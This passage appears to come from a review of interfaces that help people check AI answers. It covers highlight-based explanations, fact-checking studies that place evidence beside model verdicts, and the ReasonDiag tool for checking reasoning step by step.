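Based on the scores in the table, highlights reduce people's total mistakes only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Suppose it is right on 90 questions out of 100. Without highlights, people would reject about 19 right answers and accept about three wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject 14 right answers and accept between four and five wrong ones. They would make fewer mistakes in total, but highlights would still be the worse choice if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

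Nguyen and colleagues used this formula to estimate that HoT would improve people's accuracy in judging StrategyQA answers by about 2.4 points. But the human scores in the estimate come from arithmetic and reading questions, which rarely need outside facts. The study doesn't show how people treat an uncoloured statement they can't check against the question.

The wrong answers that people accepted show some ways highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of a football game. The model highlighted two and answered "2", but the passage mentioned a third, which a reader who checked only the highlights would also miss.

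In another case, the model highlighted the right numbers for an arithmetic problem but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The colours showed that 241 came from the question, but not whether the multiplication was right. Aswal and Hudelot's attribution scores on ProsQA had a similar limitation.

HoT also lacks a usual safeguard of highlighting because it marks the model's copy of the question, which can differ from the original. For a question about Korean immigrants, Llama-3.1-70B changed "231 women and children" to "201" in its copy, then used the altered number in its reasoning and answer. An interface could prevent this by highlighting the user's original text and rejecting any tagged phrase that doesn't appear there.

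### Explanations with the evidence alongside

HoT's readers could see the full question, but in fact-checking, the evidence is often in separate documents that a user may never open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such documents when a model also explains its verdict.

In the study, 208 crowdworkers each assessed eight claims. For each claim, participants saw a verdict of true or false from Qwen2.5-14B, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could click to read the evidence. The verdict was right for half of the claims. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

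In early tests, participants judged whether each claim was true, and they often just read the evidence and ignored the model. Warren and colleagues then changed the task so that people would have to evaluate the model's advice.

Each participant saw one of three types of explanation:

- A verdict explanation gave reasons for the verdict, with quotations from the evidence.
- An uncertainty explanation, produced with CLUE, listed agreements and conflicts that made the model more or less certain.
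- The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The verdict explanation quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could repay this energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation instead listed phrases that agreed, such as "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building" in the claim. Some participants found explanations of this kind contradictory or confusing.

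| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Usefulness of explanations (1–7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Usefulness ratings for the two full explanations didn't differ significantly either, and participants rated only the verdict explanation significantly more useful than the control. With this many participants, the study could reliably detect medium-sized effects but might have missed small ones.

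Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Far fewer people in the groups with full explanations opened everything, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Relying on an explanation is risky if it omits or misrepresents evidence, although Warren and colleagues found no significant increase in the use of wrong verdicts.

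They suggest that access to the evidence helped people stay critical. Several participants described spotting errors by comparing the explanation with the documents. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Choosing to do more research is also not quite the same as rejecting the verdict, because someone might reasonably want more information even when the verdict is right.

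Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the documents next to the answer probably made people more likely to read them, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

Readers can still misjudge the evidence they are given. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable. Participants who trusted the model more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, so the people who most need to check the evidence may be the least likely to do so.

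Both full explanations were free text that referred to the evidence, so the study doesn't compare free text with highlights. Warren and colleagues do cite earlier fact-checking studies in which attribution-based explanations had little effect on how well people judged claims. In some cases, people followed advice that was demonstrably wrong.

### Checking the reasoning step by step

A fact that a model recalls may have no source document for a reader to open. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that looks for evidence for and against such facts and checks inferences separately.

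ReasonDiag splits a chain of thought into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims. For inferences, it translates the sentences into formal logic and uses the program Z3 to check whether the conclusion follows from its premises. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. Users can click on a suspected factual error to see the evidence, or on a suspected logical error to see the premises.

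Suppose a model calculates how long the Hubble Space Telescope has been in orbit and gives its launch year as 1992 instead of 1990. Subtracting 1992 from 2025 is a sensible next step, and the model may do it correctly, but the answer will still be wrong. A reader needs to check both the launch year and the subtraction to catch errors in either.

The automatic checks raise many false alarms. On 13 annotated chains of thought, ReasonDiag found an average of 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Prompting GPT-5 to check each sentence found fewer errors (66%), but 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to find more errors. ReasonDiag flags a factual claim if its search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence, so a sentence marked in red needs checking but may still be true.

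Sixteen people from a university tried ReasonDiag on two chains of thought. One was a 97-step solution to a mathematics problem, and the other answered a baseball statistics question that needed outside facts. They rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the answer was correct. They rated it lower for how clearly it showed errors spreading (5.44), and some found the dense lines hard to follow.

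In the baseball example, one participant noticed that the model first hedged a statistic with phrases such as "I'm not sure", then repeated it in later steps as an established fact without finding new evidence. The lines between steps let him trace the confident statement back to the uncertain one, which a highlight on the question couldn't have shown.

All 16 participants used ReasonDiag, so the study had no comparison group reading plain text. The ratings show that people liked the tool, but we can't tell whether it helped them catch more errors or reject fewer good steps.

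None of these three user studies compares highlights alone with free text on questions that need outside knowledge. The R4C experiment described earlier comes closer. Crowdworkers judged rewritten explanations sufficient more often than highlights, but they weren't trying to detect wrong answers, and most of the facts came from the supplied articles.

### Matching the display to the check

The evidence so far doesn't show that any one format is best. The errors in these studies suggest which display to use for each kind of check, but this is a judgement, and nobody has tested the combination.

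Highlights work well for checking evidence that the passage states. If a model answers "Norway" to the Harbour Clock question and highlights "Jon Berg was born in Oslo", a reader can quickly see that the model used the wrong person. The highlight should appear in the original passage with the surrounding text visible, because the missing evidence may be in an unmarked sentence, as it was with the third field goal.

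A recalled fact needs its own sentence, labeled as not in the input. "Porto is in Spain" would then stand out as something to check, even next to two correctly highlighted sentences. The display should also offer a source for readers who don't know where Porto is. Results from Warren and colleagues suggest putting the relevant passage beside the answer, where people are more likely to read it than behind a link.

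A reader needs to see the premises together with the conclusion to check an inference. Suppose the passage says that Reis was born in 1950 and published the book in 1987, and a model gives her age at publication as 47. Highlighting both years makes the answer look well supported. If the display also shows "1987 − 1950 = 47", the reader can redo the subtraction and find that Reis was at most 37.
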